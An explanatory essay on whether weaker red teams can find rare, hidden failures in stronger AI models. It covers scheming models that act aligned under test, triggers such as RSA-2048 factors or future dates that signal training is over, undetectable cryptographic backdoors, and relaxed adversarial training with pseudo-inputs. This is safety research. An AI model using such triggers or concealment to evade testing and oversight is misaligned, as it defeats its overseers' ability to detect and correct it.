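# Weaker red teams searching for failures in stronger models

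## What the red team has to find, and how it can be weaker than its target

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to learn how it fails before those failures cause harm in real use. The term comes from military exercises in which one side played the enemy, and computer security later adopted it. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". People often use the term for any kind of testing, but *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), restricts it to a single phase of a broader process. In that narrower sense, a red team (also called an attacker or adversary) is whoever or whatever tries to make a particular model, the target,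 misbehave.

A red team may consist of people, language models that write attacks, or programs that search for them computationally. Until recently, the people were plainly more capable than the systems they tested. As that changes, the question is whether a weaker red team can still find a stronger model's rare failures, especially those caused by a hidden goal.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical set-up for automated red teaming. An attacker language model receives a description of a harmful behaviour and writes a prompt meant to draw it out of the target. The target answers, and a judge grades the answer. The attacker then sees its earlier prompts, the replies and the grades, and tries again, up to 25 times for each behaviour. In this paper, the attacker model also did the grading during the attack, and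 a separate judge scored the results afterwards. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of goals for which at least one attack works within a stated number of tries.

Human testers and automated searches find different attacks. Panfilov and colleagues note that human testers often miss unnatural strings of text that work very well and that automated searches with access to the model's weights uncover. But people have also come up with tricks that the automated pipelines had not produced, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense.

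In adversarial training, developers train the model on the failures that the red team finds until those inputs no longer cause failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists three ways the model can still fail afterwards. Ordinary users may enter inputs that the red team never tried, or hostile users may search harder than the red team did. The model may also behave well whenever it suspects that it is in training, then misbehave later.

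### Why one failure in a billion matters

Test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that deployed language models process billions a day. By August 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT alone, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

If each use of a model fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a billion, a test of a thousand queries has about one chance in a million of producing a failure. A billion uses have a 63% chance, and five billion have a 99% chance. So a model can pass its tests and fail within days of release, even if the test queries perfectly resemble real ones. If they don't, the risk may be higher, because real use may include kinds of input that the tests lack.

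Developers can judge a model by its average performance when rare errors are tolerable, such as one misspelt word in a billion answers, but not when a single failure is intolerable. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of an engineering assistant that is useful on almost every project but, on some very rare one, suggests building a doomsday device. The Center calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, and notes that billions of random samples may not contain a single input that leads to it. This is why it makes sense to have a red team search for such failures instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample.

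### Failures that hide and failures that don't

A failure state is a condition in which the model behaves unacceptably, whether or not anyone knows an input that causes it. A trigger is the feature of an input or situation that puts the model into that state.

Models fail for different reasons, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that shows two of them. An agent, a program that learns to act from rewards, had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible. This was an accidental failure, in which the agent's competence broke down. The researchers then restored the view and replaced the expert with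 an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully avoided every obstacle while following the anti-expert closely, and kept collecting penalties that it could observe.

The second result is goal misgeneralization, in which a model competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. The training rewards were correct throughout, but "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the bot" earned the same reward. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model based only on its behaviour, so their definition doesn't require the model to have an inner representation of a goal or a "desire".

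*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler case. An agent learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

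A scheming model behaves well during training or testing so that it can pursue a hidden goal later. *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses "scheming" for systems that understand how their training works and play along with it specifically to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Such systems pretend to be aligned (to have the aims their developers want) on the tests meant to reveal their motives.

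Scheming differs from the other failures because the target itself works to keep the failure from being found. The upside-down agent doesn't do this, and neither does the CoinRun agent, which openly runs past the coin once a tester has moved it. To find failures like these, the red team has to think of the right test. Running more tests, and more varied ones, should help because the failure appears whenever the trigger does. When the target is a schemer, its own ability makes the search harder. The better it can tell that it is being tested (its evaluation awareness), the fewer convincing triggers the red team can put in front of it. A gap in ability between the two sides therefore matters most when the target is scheming.

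The question sorts failures by how hard they are to find, not by how much harm they do. The agent that followed the anti-expert, for example, earned less reward than it would have by standing still. A system can also move from one group to the other. Langosco and colleagues warn that a system that competently pursues the wrong goal may come to deceive its operators because deception serves that goal, and from then on it belongs with the schemers. The system that *Scheming AIs* calls a training gamer falls between the two groups. It understands its training and cares about reward in the current episode, so it will fake good behaviour when that earns reward, but it may misbehave openly if the reward happens to favour bad behaviour.

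### What "weaker" means

Panfilov and colleagues measure weakness by general ability. They define the capability gap as the difference between the attacker's and the target's scores on a benchmark, chiefly MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. This gap can be calculated for any pair of language models, and in their experiments attacks succeeded less often as the target's lead grew. But an exam score is a rough measure of skill at attacking, and one can rise without the other.

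In a narrow domain such as the board game Go, one can compare skill directly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, but lose to human amateurs. The researchers wanted this result because an adversary that beat both might just be a better Go player. Since KataGo beats the amateurs who beat the adversary, the natural explanation is that the adversary exploits a specific weakness in KataGo.

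Wang and colleagues also reported training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system. One of their adversaries took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single graphics processor of their reference type, or 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. Their more robust attack took less than 14% of that budget. Both used less compute than KataGo, so neither result can be explained by training another KataGo for longer.

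An adversary can be weak in one of these senses and strong in another. A small research group might run a very capable attack model on a tiny budget, and an expert in one domain might use a program with no general ability.

### What can make up for weakness

A red team can be weaker than its target because it needs only one success, while the target has to behave well every time. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each try, 25 tries give a 22% chance of at least one success, and 500 tries give more than 99%. Jones and colleagues found that some queries which a model nearly always refuses do yield harmful instructions after enough repetition. But repetition only helps if the attack has some chance of working. If a failure requires a specific trigger and none of the red team's attacks contains it, more tries won't find that failure.

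The red team can also reset the target. Wang and colleagues assumed that the opponent's weights never change, so KataGo learned nothing from its defeats and the adversary could exploit the same weakness repeatedly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a related advantage: a model facing a one-off final check may know only part of what the check involves and cannot practise against it by trial and error. This advantage shrinks if developers use the results to abort training runs or adjust settings, because they are then, in effect, selecting for models that pass.

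Being able to choose the scenario is perhaps a weaker red team's most underrated advantage. Langosco and colleagues exposed their agent's failure by moving a coin, which takes no skill at the game. This advantage is less reliable against a schemer, because the scenario has to be convincing and a more capable target may notice what is wrong with it.

Red teams also differ in how much access they have to the target. With black-box access, the red team sees only outputs. Grey-box access also lets it query internal outputs. Wang and colleagues, for example, could ask KataGo's network for its move probabilities in any position, but could not read the weights. White-box access gives the red team the weights and therefore the gradients, which show how a small change to each number in the calculation would shift the result. A search can follow gradients towards misbehaviour without understanding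 anything. The FAR.AI essay says the "adversary" in practice might be a "relatively stupid optimization process".

Finally, the red team can specialise in beating one opponent. Wang and colleagues' adversary started from random weights and learned only from games against KataGo, first against early, weak versions and then later ones.

How far these results generalize depends on what the red team is looking for. The FAR.AI essay's best guess was that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit every current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task. But an exploit in this sense is any failure the attacker can use, such as any win against KataGo. A red team searching for a hidden goal may have to find one particular trigger, and finding a hundred other failures does not in itself bring it closer to that trigger.

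### Three kinds of search

In the simplest version, the red team has to find an actual input on which the target misbehaves. This requirement is sometimes too strict, because the target may easily recognise a trigger that is practically impossible for the red team to produce. Researchers have therefore proposed looser requirements.

A pseudo-input is a description of a situation, such as "the input contains X", which someone judges without producing an input that fits it. This makes the adversary's work easier but the judge's harder, since nobody can run a model on a description. In activation perturbation, the adversary directly changes the activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output, instead of searching for an input. It does this by gradient search or by adding noise, to see whether misbehaviour appears. This can cause false alarms, because the change may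 force the network into a state that no real input would cause.

| Search | What the adversary must produce | Access it needs | Who judges the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input search | An actual input on which the target misbehaves | Black-box is enough; more access can help | A person or program that reads the target's output |
| Pseudo-input | A description of a situation | Enough insight into the target to predict its behaviour, which probably means white-box | An overseer who estimates what the target would do in that situation |
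| Activation perturbation | A change to the activations | White-box | A person or program that reads the output, and someone who decides whether a real input could have the same effect |

All of these searches depend on the judge, which may also be weaker than the target. If the target can mislead the judge, a failure can go undetected even when the search triggers it. The Alignment Research Center's proposals assume a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophic output and that a useful model would almost never set off. The Center says it does not know how to build such a detector.

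### The locked model

An imaginary model makes the three searches easier to compare. It does everything its developers want, with one exception. Its weights contain a key, a random string of 64 binary digits, and the model checks every input for that string. If the key is there, the model misbehaves as badly as it can. If not, it behaves exactly as a safe model would. There are 2⁶⁴ possible keys, about 18 billion billion. A string with 63 correct digits has the same effect as no key at all, so the red team gets no hint that it is getting warmer. (A real network might well leak such hints. The example leaves them out on purpose.)

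The absence of hints also prevents forecasters from predicting rare failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes forecasts that start from a risk score for each test input, which measures how close the input comes to causing a failure. A forecaster who sees only common inputs can't succeed if the scores on those inputs carry little information about the scores on rare ones, and in the locked model they carry none.

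Comparing 64 digits takes no intelligence, so the locked model needn't be more capable than its attackers. If a red team can only submit inputs, being more capable doesn't improve its chance of guessing the key on each try. The lock could be sabotage by a person, or it could stand for a scheming model that waits for a signal no tester can forge, and the two look alike from the outside. A search over inputs has to produce the key itself. The pseudo-input "the input contains the key" can be written without knowing the digits, though someone must first suspect that there is a lock. An activation perturbation might set the result of the comparison to "match" without any key, if the search can find where the network represents that result.

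## Theoretical limits on finding an input that triggers a failure

A red team that can only submit inputs has to guess the locked model's key. At a billion guesses a second, trying all 2⁶⁴ keys would take about 585 years, and the search would succeed after half that time on average. Every guess requires running the target model, so a billion a second is optimistic. At ten billion queries a day, which is closer to the traffic of a widely used model, trying every key would take five million years at one key per query.

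The red team can search faster by packing many guesses into one input. A string of a million binary digits contains almost a million overlapping 64-digit stretches, which would cut the search from five million years to about five. But whoever builds the lock can cancel this gain by using a longer key. Each extra digit doubles the work of searching, so going from 64 to 128 digits multiplies it by 18 billion billion, while the model has to compare only 64 more digits.

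### Why the tester runs out before the world does

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, made a more general argument in 2018. Suppose finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year is a little under 2²⁵ seconds, so a tester who searches for a year finds about 24 failures. A thousand times as much computing power adds only about ten more. If real use amounts to a search a billion times as large as the tester's, it reaches about 30 failures that the tester never saw. Christiano concluded that because the world is far more complex than any training procedure, it will inevitably expose kinds of failure that testers can't.

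The 2ᴺ figure is only an illustration. The argument holds only if each failure takes much more work to find than the one before and the model has many failures. If a model had only 20, the same tester would find the last of them within a month.

A tester who wants a guarantee loses the advantage of needing only one success. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Christiano's argument that adversarial training has to uncover every way the model could fail, because one missed failure is enough for a catastrophe. Shah thought an adversary with enough extra information might find every failure, but he doubted that anyone could know it had.

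Christiano had also discussed two other techniques, verification and transparency, and Shah had doubts about both. Verification means proving that no input leads to bad behaviour. This requires an exact specification of "bad", which nobody can write, so Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model as the specification. Shah expected this to take a lot of computation, since a proof might need to query the specification far more often than training queries the model. Christiano replied that the extra computation could be modest if the property is easy to satisfy and the trained task is hard. Transparency means looking inside the model. Shah thought this would add safety but not guarantee it, because nobody can be sure that the tools reveal every failure in a form people understand.

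Christiano thought that all these techniques were much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the model. He attributed part of the field's pessimism to people imagining the model being smarter than the overseer. He hoped to produce a smarter overseer through "amplification", which roughly means giving human judges help from AI systems. A red team that is weaker than its target and has no such help is therefore working in the conditions he was least confident about.

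### Easy to check, hard to produce

Christiano's best-known example replaces the 64-digit key with the problem of factoring RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published for a factoring contest. The number is the product of two large primes that nobody has made public.

A model could behave well unless its input contains two numbers, both greater than one, that multiply to RSA-2048. A computer can multiply two numbers of about 300 digits in a tiny fraction of a second, so the model could run this check on every input. The adversary in training can't find the factors, even if it understands exactly how the model works, so it never sees the model misbehave and has nothing to penalise. If someone later factors the number and publishes the answer, an ordinary document containing the factors could trigger the failure.

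Evan Hubinger, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), explains why a deceptive model might use such a trigger as a sign that training is over. The factors will almost certainly not appear while an adversary is testing the model, but they are fairly likely to appear at some point after release.

With the 64-digit lock, a red team that can read the model's weights and find the comparison can copy out the key, whereas the RSA model stores only the product, which is public anyway. Ability also matters more with the RSA lock, because a better mathematician might find a faster way to factor, which would let a strong red team open a lock that a weak one could not.

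As of 5 December 2026, no one has published a factorization of RSA-2048. The largest number from the contest that anyone has factored is RSA-896. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring it with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that this took about 30 years of work for a single graphics processor. Extrapolating from a formula, it estimates that RSA-2048 would take 35 billion times as much work with the same method, or about a trillion processor-years. This estimate ignores practical bottlenecks such as memory.

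New mathematics could make the estimate irrelevant. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the systems affected or publish their methods. Two days earlier, bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) had relayed a Financial Times report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that RSA-2048 was not among those systems. Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence for rumours of a break, which Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing. RSA-2048 therefore still appears secure, but a laboratory whose private models are ahead of published mathematics might one day break this kind of encryption before anyone else can.

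Hubinger generalises the RSA example to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. The date is a simple case, since a model trained on web text could wait until the year is later than any in its training data. A tester can type a later date but can't easily fake the evidence that goes with it, such as a year of news. The obstacle here is the gap in ability between tester and target, whereas in the RSA case it is the arithmetic.

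A hash function, which scrambles any text into a string of fixed length, gives a harder condition. The function SHA-512 outputs 512 binary digits, and a model could wait for a text whose output is all zeros. Checking a text is trivial. The obvious way to find one is to try about 2⁵¹² texts, and nobody has proved that such a text exists. With RSA-2048, a tester who has understood the model can at least be certain that a trigger exists, because the number is known to have factors. With the hash, the tester can't establish even that. (Pseudo-inputs are the way round that Hubinger explores.)

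But the hash lock is also much less dangerous, because if nobody can produce the text, it won't turn up in real use either. A trigger that the tester can't find matters when it could still arise from outside events or come from someone else. In Christiano's example, it would arise from progress in mathematics.

### Backdoors that a dishonest trainer can plant

In cryptographers' versions of the problem, someone with a secret key creates the trigger. Suppose a bank pays a company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate program but keeps a key that it can use to get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits. This hidden mechanism is called a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the bank may have no practical way of detecting the backdoor.

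In their definition, honest training produces a classifier h, which labels each input −1 or 1. Dishonest training produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proofs depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, which are widely trusted but unproved.

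One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The dishonest trainer adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original classifier and treats part of every input as a possible signature. The checker overrides the classifier if the signature is valid, and otherwise the program answers exactly as the original would.

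Another construction hides the backdoor in a network's random weights. In a method called random Fourier features, the first layer has random weights, and training adjusts only the layer on top. The dishonest trainer follows this method but draws the first layer's weights from a doctored distribution. Adding the secret key to any input then flips the sign of every feature, which flips the network's answer. Telling these weights from honest ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe to be intractable.

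The two constructions protect different things:

| Backdoor | Black-box examiner | White-box examiner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature checker, added to any model | Can't tell that there is a backdoor and can't find an input that triggers it | May notice the checker, which nothing conceals, but still can't find an input that triggers it |
| Doctored random features, in networks with one hidden layer | Can't tell the network from an honest one | Still can't tell the network from an honest one, even with the training data |

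The signature result is the bigger obstacle to input search. It applies to every kind of model, and finding even one input on which the two programs differ would require forging a signature. A more intelligent attacker does no better unless it can break the signature scheme. Seeing old triggers doesn't help an attacker make new ones, but with the doctored features, anyone who sees both an altered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the key.

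*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out another weakness of the doctored features. Someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the key does. So this backdoor hides the trainer's cheating, but it doesn't stop a red team from making the network fail.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the random-features backdoor with two ordinary scientific programming libraries, which shows that planting it takes no special tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models. This result is much weaker than the theorem's guarantee, which covers every efficient test.

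Removing a backdoor without finding it is also hard. Goldwasser and colleagues show that further training may leave the signature checker unchanged, and that a trainer can rebuild any network so that gradient descent doesn't change it. The bank could instead add random noise to each application and average the answers. This works only if the bank knows roughly how far an altered application can differ from a genuine one, and a trainer who expects the noise can plan for larger alterations.

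### From classifiers to language models

Andis Draguns and colleagues extended the idea to transformers, the networks behind today's language models, in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes their method as compiling cryptographic operations directly into the model's weights. "Unelicitable" means that someone without the secret can't find an input that triggers the bad behaviour, even with full access to the weights, which makes this close to a working version of the RSA model.

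Later work has tried to combine this with concealment. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box results of 2022 apply only to single-layer networks whose weights are drawn from a known random distribution, unlike those of pre-trained models. It also describes a method for arbitrary networks, including language models, that relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical way of scrambling a program to hide how it works.

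Bogdanov and colleagues achieve both properties in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers neither amplify nor shrink differences too much. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish the backdoored network from one without a backdoor. The backdoor gives the trainer pairs of very different inputs for which the network produces almost the same output, and no efficient search can find these pairs. The trainer could, for example, craft an image that the network confuses with another one, but couldn't use the pairs to make the network do whatever they like.

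In these results, a searcher that can't break the cryptography fails, however capable it is otherwise. Relative weakness does matter in a result by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025). *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves that some contrived models obey harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones.

### Whether ordinary training could produce such a lock

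All these theorems are existence proofs about models deliberately built to have the property. None shows that ordinary training produces a cryptographic lock, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that cryptography nearly always depends on exact arithmetic in rigid structures, where a small change can destroy the security. Networks trained on noisy data don't easily express such operations.

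Kaneko proves that if a backdoor's trigger rule is too hard for any efficient defender to learn, it is also too hard for an attacker to install through training examples. Suppose an attacker marks some examples as triggers and trains a model to misbehave on them. If the model then misbehaves on new triggers but not on other inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule that separates the two. A defender with as many marked examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. Draguns and colleagues avoid this limit because they write the weights directly.

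Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number in a single secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed the rule with 85–93% accuracy. In the other version, the trigger depended on all 16 numbers, combined using secret weights. The models memorised many of their training examples, but on new ones both attacker and defender did no better than chance.

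This helps a red team less than it may appear to, because Kaneko's defender starts with a representative set of triggers, while a red team is usually looking for its first. In the locked model, a few inputs containing the 64-digit key would be enough to reveal it. Because the key is so easy to learn from examples, the theorem does not rule out an attacker training it into the model, but a red team with no examples would find it as hard to guess as before. The theorem excludes only locks that stay secure after the defender has seen many keys.

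A scheming model might not need training to acquire a trigger that is hard to find. If it can reason about its situation and multiply large numbers, it could plan to misbehave only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. The difficulty of learning cryptography from examples wouldn't prevent this, though no one has shown that a model does it.

In a reply to the pessimists that also applies here, Christiano distinguishes malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, from benign ones, in which it is merely incompetent. A model trained by gradient descent is intelligent only because intelligence improved its results in training, so a part that never did anything in training could not have become intelligent. A malign failure must therefore use parts of the model that are also active in training, where they behave well because conditions are different.

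He illustrates this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. Behavioural tests might suggest that the humans will faithfully solve whatever they receive. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape. During the tests, the humans are already thinking about escape, even though no test prompts them to attempt it.

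Shah at first took this argument to assume that models generalize poorly beyond their training data. Christiano replied that he was claiming only that the intelligent parts must do *something* in training, and Shah accepted the clarification. The argument doesn't cover the backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues, because the trainer can add parts by hand and the bad behaviour, flipping an answer, needs no intelligence. It is more promising for a scheming model, which would have to keep checking whether it had seen the factors of RSA-2048, even though they would never appear in training. The red team still couldn't produce the factors, but it might catch the model checking for them, unless the model had disguised the check.

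Christiano called the argument "extremely subtle" and warned against relying on it too heavily. If developers repeatedly find failures by looking inside a model and train them away, they may remove only the ones they can understand. He thought developers should treat a potentially catastrophic failure found this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they had great faith in their methods.

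## Pseudo-inputs, or describing a dangerous situation without producing it

Christiano proposes letting the adversary describe an input it cannot produce. Such a description is called a pseudo-input, for example "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". In relaxed adversarial training, which Hubinger formalised in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an overseer, which may be a person with AI help, judges whether the model would misbehave in the situation described. If the overseer judges that it would, the developers penalise the model in training as though the adversary had produced a real input.

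### Which descriptions are fair

The scheme targets only "unacceptable" behaviour, a much narrower category than poor performance. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. Christiano wanted a standard strict enough that developers could be happy with any model that always met it and earned a high reward on average. He also wanted it lenient enough that meeting it wouldn't make a hard task much harder.

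He then set two conditions on pseudo-inputs. First, it must still be easy enough for a model never to behave unacceptably on any of them. Second, if the model does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find such a pseudo-input easily.

These conditions are in tension. Allowing more kinds of description makes the adversary's work easier, but some descriptions would make even a perfectly safe model fail. The rules therefore allow "an input that contains X" but not "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because the second description already includes the misbehaviour.

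It can be reasonable to penalise a model for what it would do in a situation that nobody can create, though this may seem harsh. The personal notes *low vs high stakes alignment* give the example of a model with a rule to kill all humans if it ever receives the solution to a certain logic problem. Developers can object to that rule even if they can't solve the problem.

### From a verdict to a probability

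In Christiano's version, the overseer identifies a pseudo-input on which a model M is particularly likely to recommend something unacceptable, then judges whether M is in fact unacceptable on that pseudo-input. If so, M receives a penalty.

Hubinger saw two drawbacks. Someone has to write rules that keep out the unfair descriptions, and a yes-or-no answer gives a situation that will arise tomorrow the same weight as one that almost certainly never will. He replaced the verdict with an estimate. If α is the condition that the adversary names, then

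P(unacceptable) ≈ max over α of P(α) · P(unacceptable | α)

P(α) is the chance that an input in deployment meets the condition α, and P(unacceptable | α) is the chance that the model behaves unacceptably on such an input. The adversary looks for the α that maximizes the product of these probabilities, and that product becomes the penalty. Unfair descriptions no longer need to be banned, because if the adversary proposes "the model decides to kill everyone" and the model is safe, a good overseer will give that condition a probability close to zero, making the penalty close to zero too.

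Multiplying the two factors gives the probability that α holds *and* the model behaves unacceptably. This can't exceed the total probability that the model behaves unacceptably, so every product is a lower bound on the true risk. The adversary searches for an α that raises this bound. A low result is reassuring only if the search was thorough, because a poor search also gives a low result.

In a footnote, Hubinger claimed that the approximation is exact if and only if some available α holds in precisely the cases where the model behaves unacceptably. A commenter pointed out that the "only if" is wrong. Suppose the only α available is always true. Then P(α) is 1, the other factor is the overall risk, and the product is exact even though α contains no information about when the model fails. Exactness requires only that the best α cover every case of unacceptable behaviour, and it may cover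 any number of harmless cases too.

A condition can make the formula exact and still be useless. With the always-true condition, the overseer must already know the overall risk, which is what the formula was meant to help estimate. A narrow condition makes the second factor easier to judge but may leave out other failures. Suppose a model has a hundred unrelated triggers, each with a one in 100,000 chance of turning up. The total risk is about one in a thousand, but the product for the best single trigger is a hundred times smaller. The adversary could close the gap by joining the triggers with "or", but only if it had found all hundred. And if a model misbehaves purely at random, no condition can pick out inputs where failure is more likely.

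Probabilities are also awkward when α concerns a mathematical fact, since such facts are either true or false. Hubinger suggests instead asking the overseer for the break-even price of a bet that pays one dollar if α holds and the model behaves unacceptably, and returns the stake if α is false. This price serves as P(unacceptable | α).

### The locked model in numbers

Suppose that only one person, who helped to train the locked model, has the 64-digit key. The adversary names the condition α, "an input contains the key". For simplicity, P(α) covers the model's whole time in use, as in a variant of Hubinger's formula, so it is the chance that at least one input ever meets the condition. The overseer puts it at 0.001. The model is certain to misbehave if it receives the key, so P(unacceptable | α) is 1 and the product of the two probabilities is 0.001. Developers who accept a risk of at most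 one in a million would have to reject the model.

Other conditions leave the overseer with more or less to work out:

| Condition α | P(α) | P(unacceptable given α) | Product | What the overseer has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An input contains the key | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | What a match does, and how likely the key's owner is to use it |
| An input contains the key and is in French | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | The same, and how likely the owner is to write in French |
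| The key's owner tries to do harm through the model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | What a match does, and how often such a person would use the key |
| Always true | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | The overall risk, with no help from α |
| The model misbehaves | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | The overall risk, with no help from α |

The condition about French misses nine-tenths of the risk. The last two conditions give the right total but don't make the problem easier, because all the difficulty is in the second factor with "always true" and in the first with "the model misbehaves".

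The figure of 0.001 is a judgement about what one person might do, not the odds of hitting the key by accident. A random input of a million binary digits has about a 5 in 100 trillion chance of containing the key. To name the condition, the adversary had to suspect that the model compares its input with a stored string and that a match triggers bad behaviour. An adversary that had seen only the model's outputs would have no reason to pick this condition over millions of others.

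### Whether naming the condition is the hard part

Christiano himself raised this objection, calling the implementation of a good adversary the "most fundamental obstruction". Hubinger's formula can make the adversary's job arbitrarily easy, because it permits empty conditions such as "the model misbehaves". But the work "still has to happen somewhere", as Hubinger puts it, and the overseer then has to do it.

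Hubinger gives two reasons for keeping the adversary, even though one could ask the overseer for the overall risk directly. Developers can restrict the adversary to conditions of a form that the overseer can easily check. They can also train the adversary by rewarding it with the overseer's estimate for each condition it proposes.

A separate adversary might itself be untrustworthy. Hubinger suggests giving it a task so narrow that it never learns complex deception. For example, it could be a pure theorem prover that proves statements of the form "if α, then there is an input on which the model behaves unacceptably" and is rewarded more when the assumption α is more probable.

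How hard it is to name α depends on the failure. With the locked model, almost all the difficulty is in discovering the lock. With a scheming model, naming α could be the easier part. A weak red team needs no special ability to list situations in which a schemer might act, such as "the model is convinced that nobody can shut it down any more", and can write the list in an afternoon. It is harder to estimate what this particular model would do in each situation, and a red team less capable than the target is at a disadvantage there.

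### What the overseer has to get right

The overseer's estimates must be calibrated, at least in the sense that when it puts the risk below some limit, the risk really is below that limit. For this it needs a good picture of deployment, and it has to predict the model's behaviour in situations it can't sample because nobody can produce an input that fits. Hubinger thinks this may still be tractable. A condition that the model doesn't know about and can't test for shouldn't affect its behaviour, so the overseer can ignore it. An overseer that knows everything the model knows has a real chance of considering all the remaining conditions, but a less knowledgeable overseer can't count on doing so.

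A bad model must also be unable to convince the overseer that it is safe. The overseer can meet this requirement without proving that the model is bad. It can start out uncertain and stay that way until it sees enough of the model's workings to know that it would have noticed a problem. The adversary then only needs to name a moderately plausible failure that the visible parts of the model don't rule out.

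Under this policy, an opaque model fails by default, even if it is perfectly safe. Suppose the overseer can't see into a model and thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that it contains a lock, with the same one in a thousand chance that someone would use the key. The product is 0.00001, ten times the limit of one in a million. The scheme is therefore useful only if developers can find a safe model that is transparent enough for the overseer to be nearly certain it is safe. Hubinger considers this the most critical requirement. If no method can make a competitive model that transparent, he sees little chance for the approach as he presents it.

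Some models would be particularly hard to assess. One might predict what the overseer will object to and misbehave only when it expects no objection. The trigger would then be the overseer's blind spot, which the overseer can't easily describe. Hubinger suggests that the model's training history would help, since it might show how the model learned to predict objections. Another model might be honest now but become deceptive if it had longer to think or learned more about its situation. Its weights needn't contain any plan to deceive, so the overseer would have to foresee a conclusion the model hasn't reached.

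Another commenter raised a further problem, which comes from training on the overseer's estimates. If developers penalise a model whenever the overseer spots something wrong, the model may end up with faults that the overseer can't spot. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but he hoped that the overseer would only have to work until a model becomes deceptive. Until then, gradient descent may happen to exploit flaws in the overseer, but no model is deliberately looking for them. He thought this was an ordinary overfitting problem and probably solvable.

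### An overseer built from the model it oversees

Hubinger's overseer is an amplified version of the model itself. In the simplest case, this is a person who answers the questions with the model's help, using their own judgement and drawing on the model for knowledge they lack. The scheme tries to make the overseer strong enough to know more about the model than the model knows about itself, so it doesn't show that a weak overseer is good enough.

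But if the model is a schemer, the person is asking a schemer for advice on whether to trust it. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem. He points out that the procedure doesn't need to fix a thoroughly bad model, as long as it prevents one from arising during training. Early on, people can do much of the oversight. Later, developers can use an older version of the model that they trust to help check newer ones.

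Suppose a new version of a model needs at least r training steps before it could deceive an overseer built from the old one. After r − 1 steps, the overseer runs a binary search through the versions saved since the last check to find when unacceptable behaviour first appeared. If r is 1,000, this takes about ten examinations. The developers then return to the last version before it appeared and retrain to avoid the fault.

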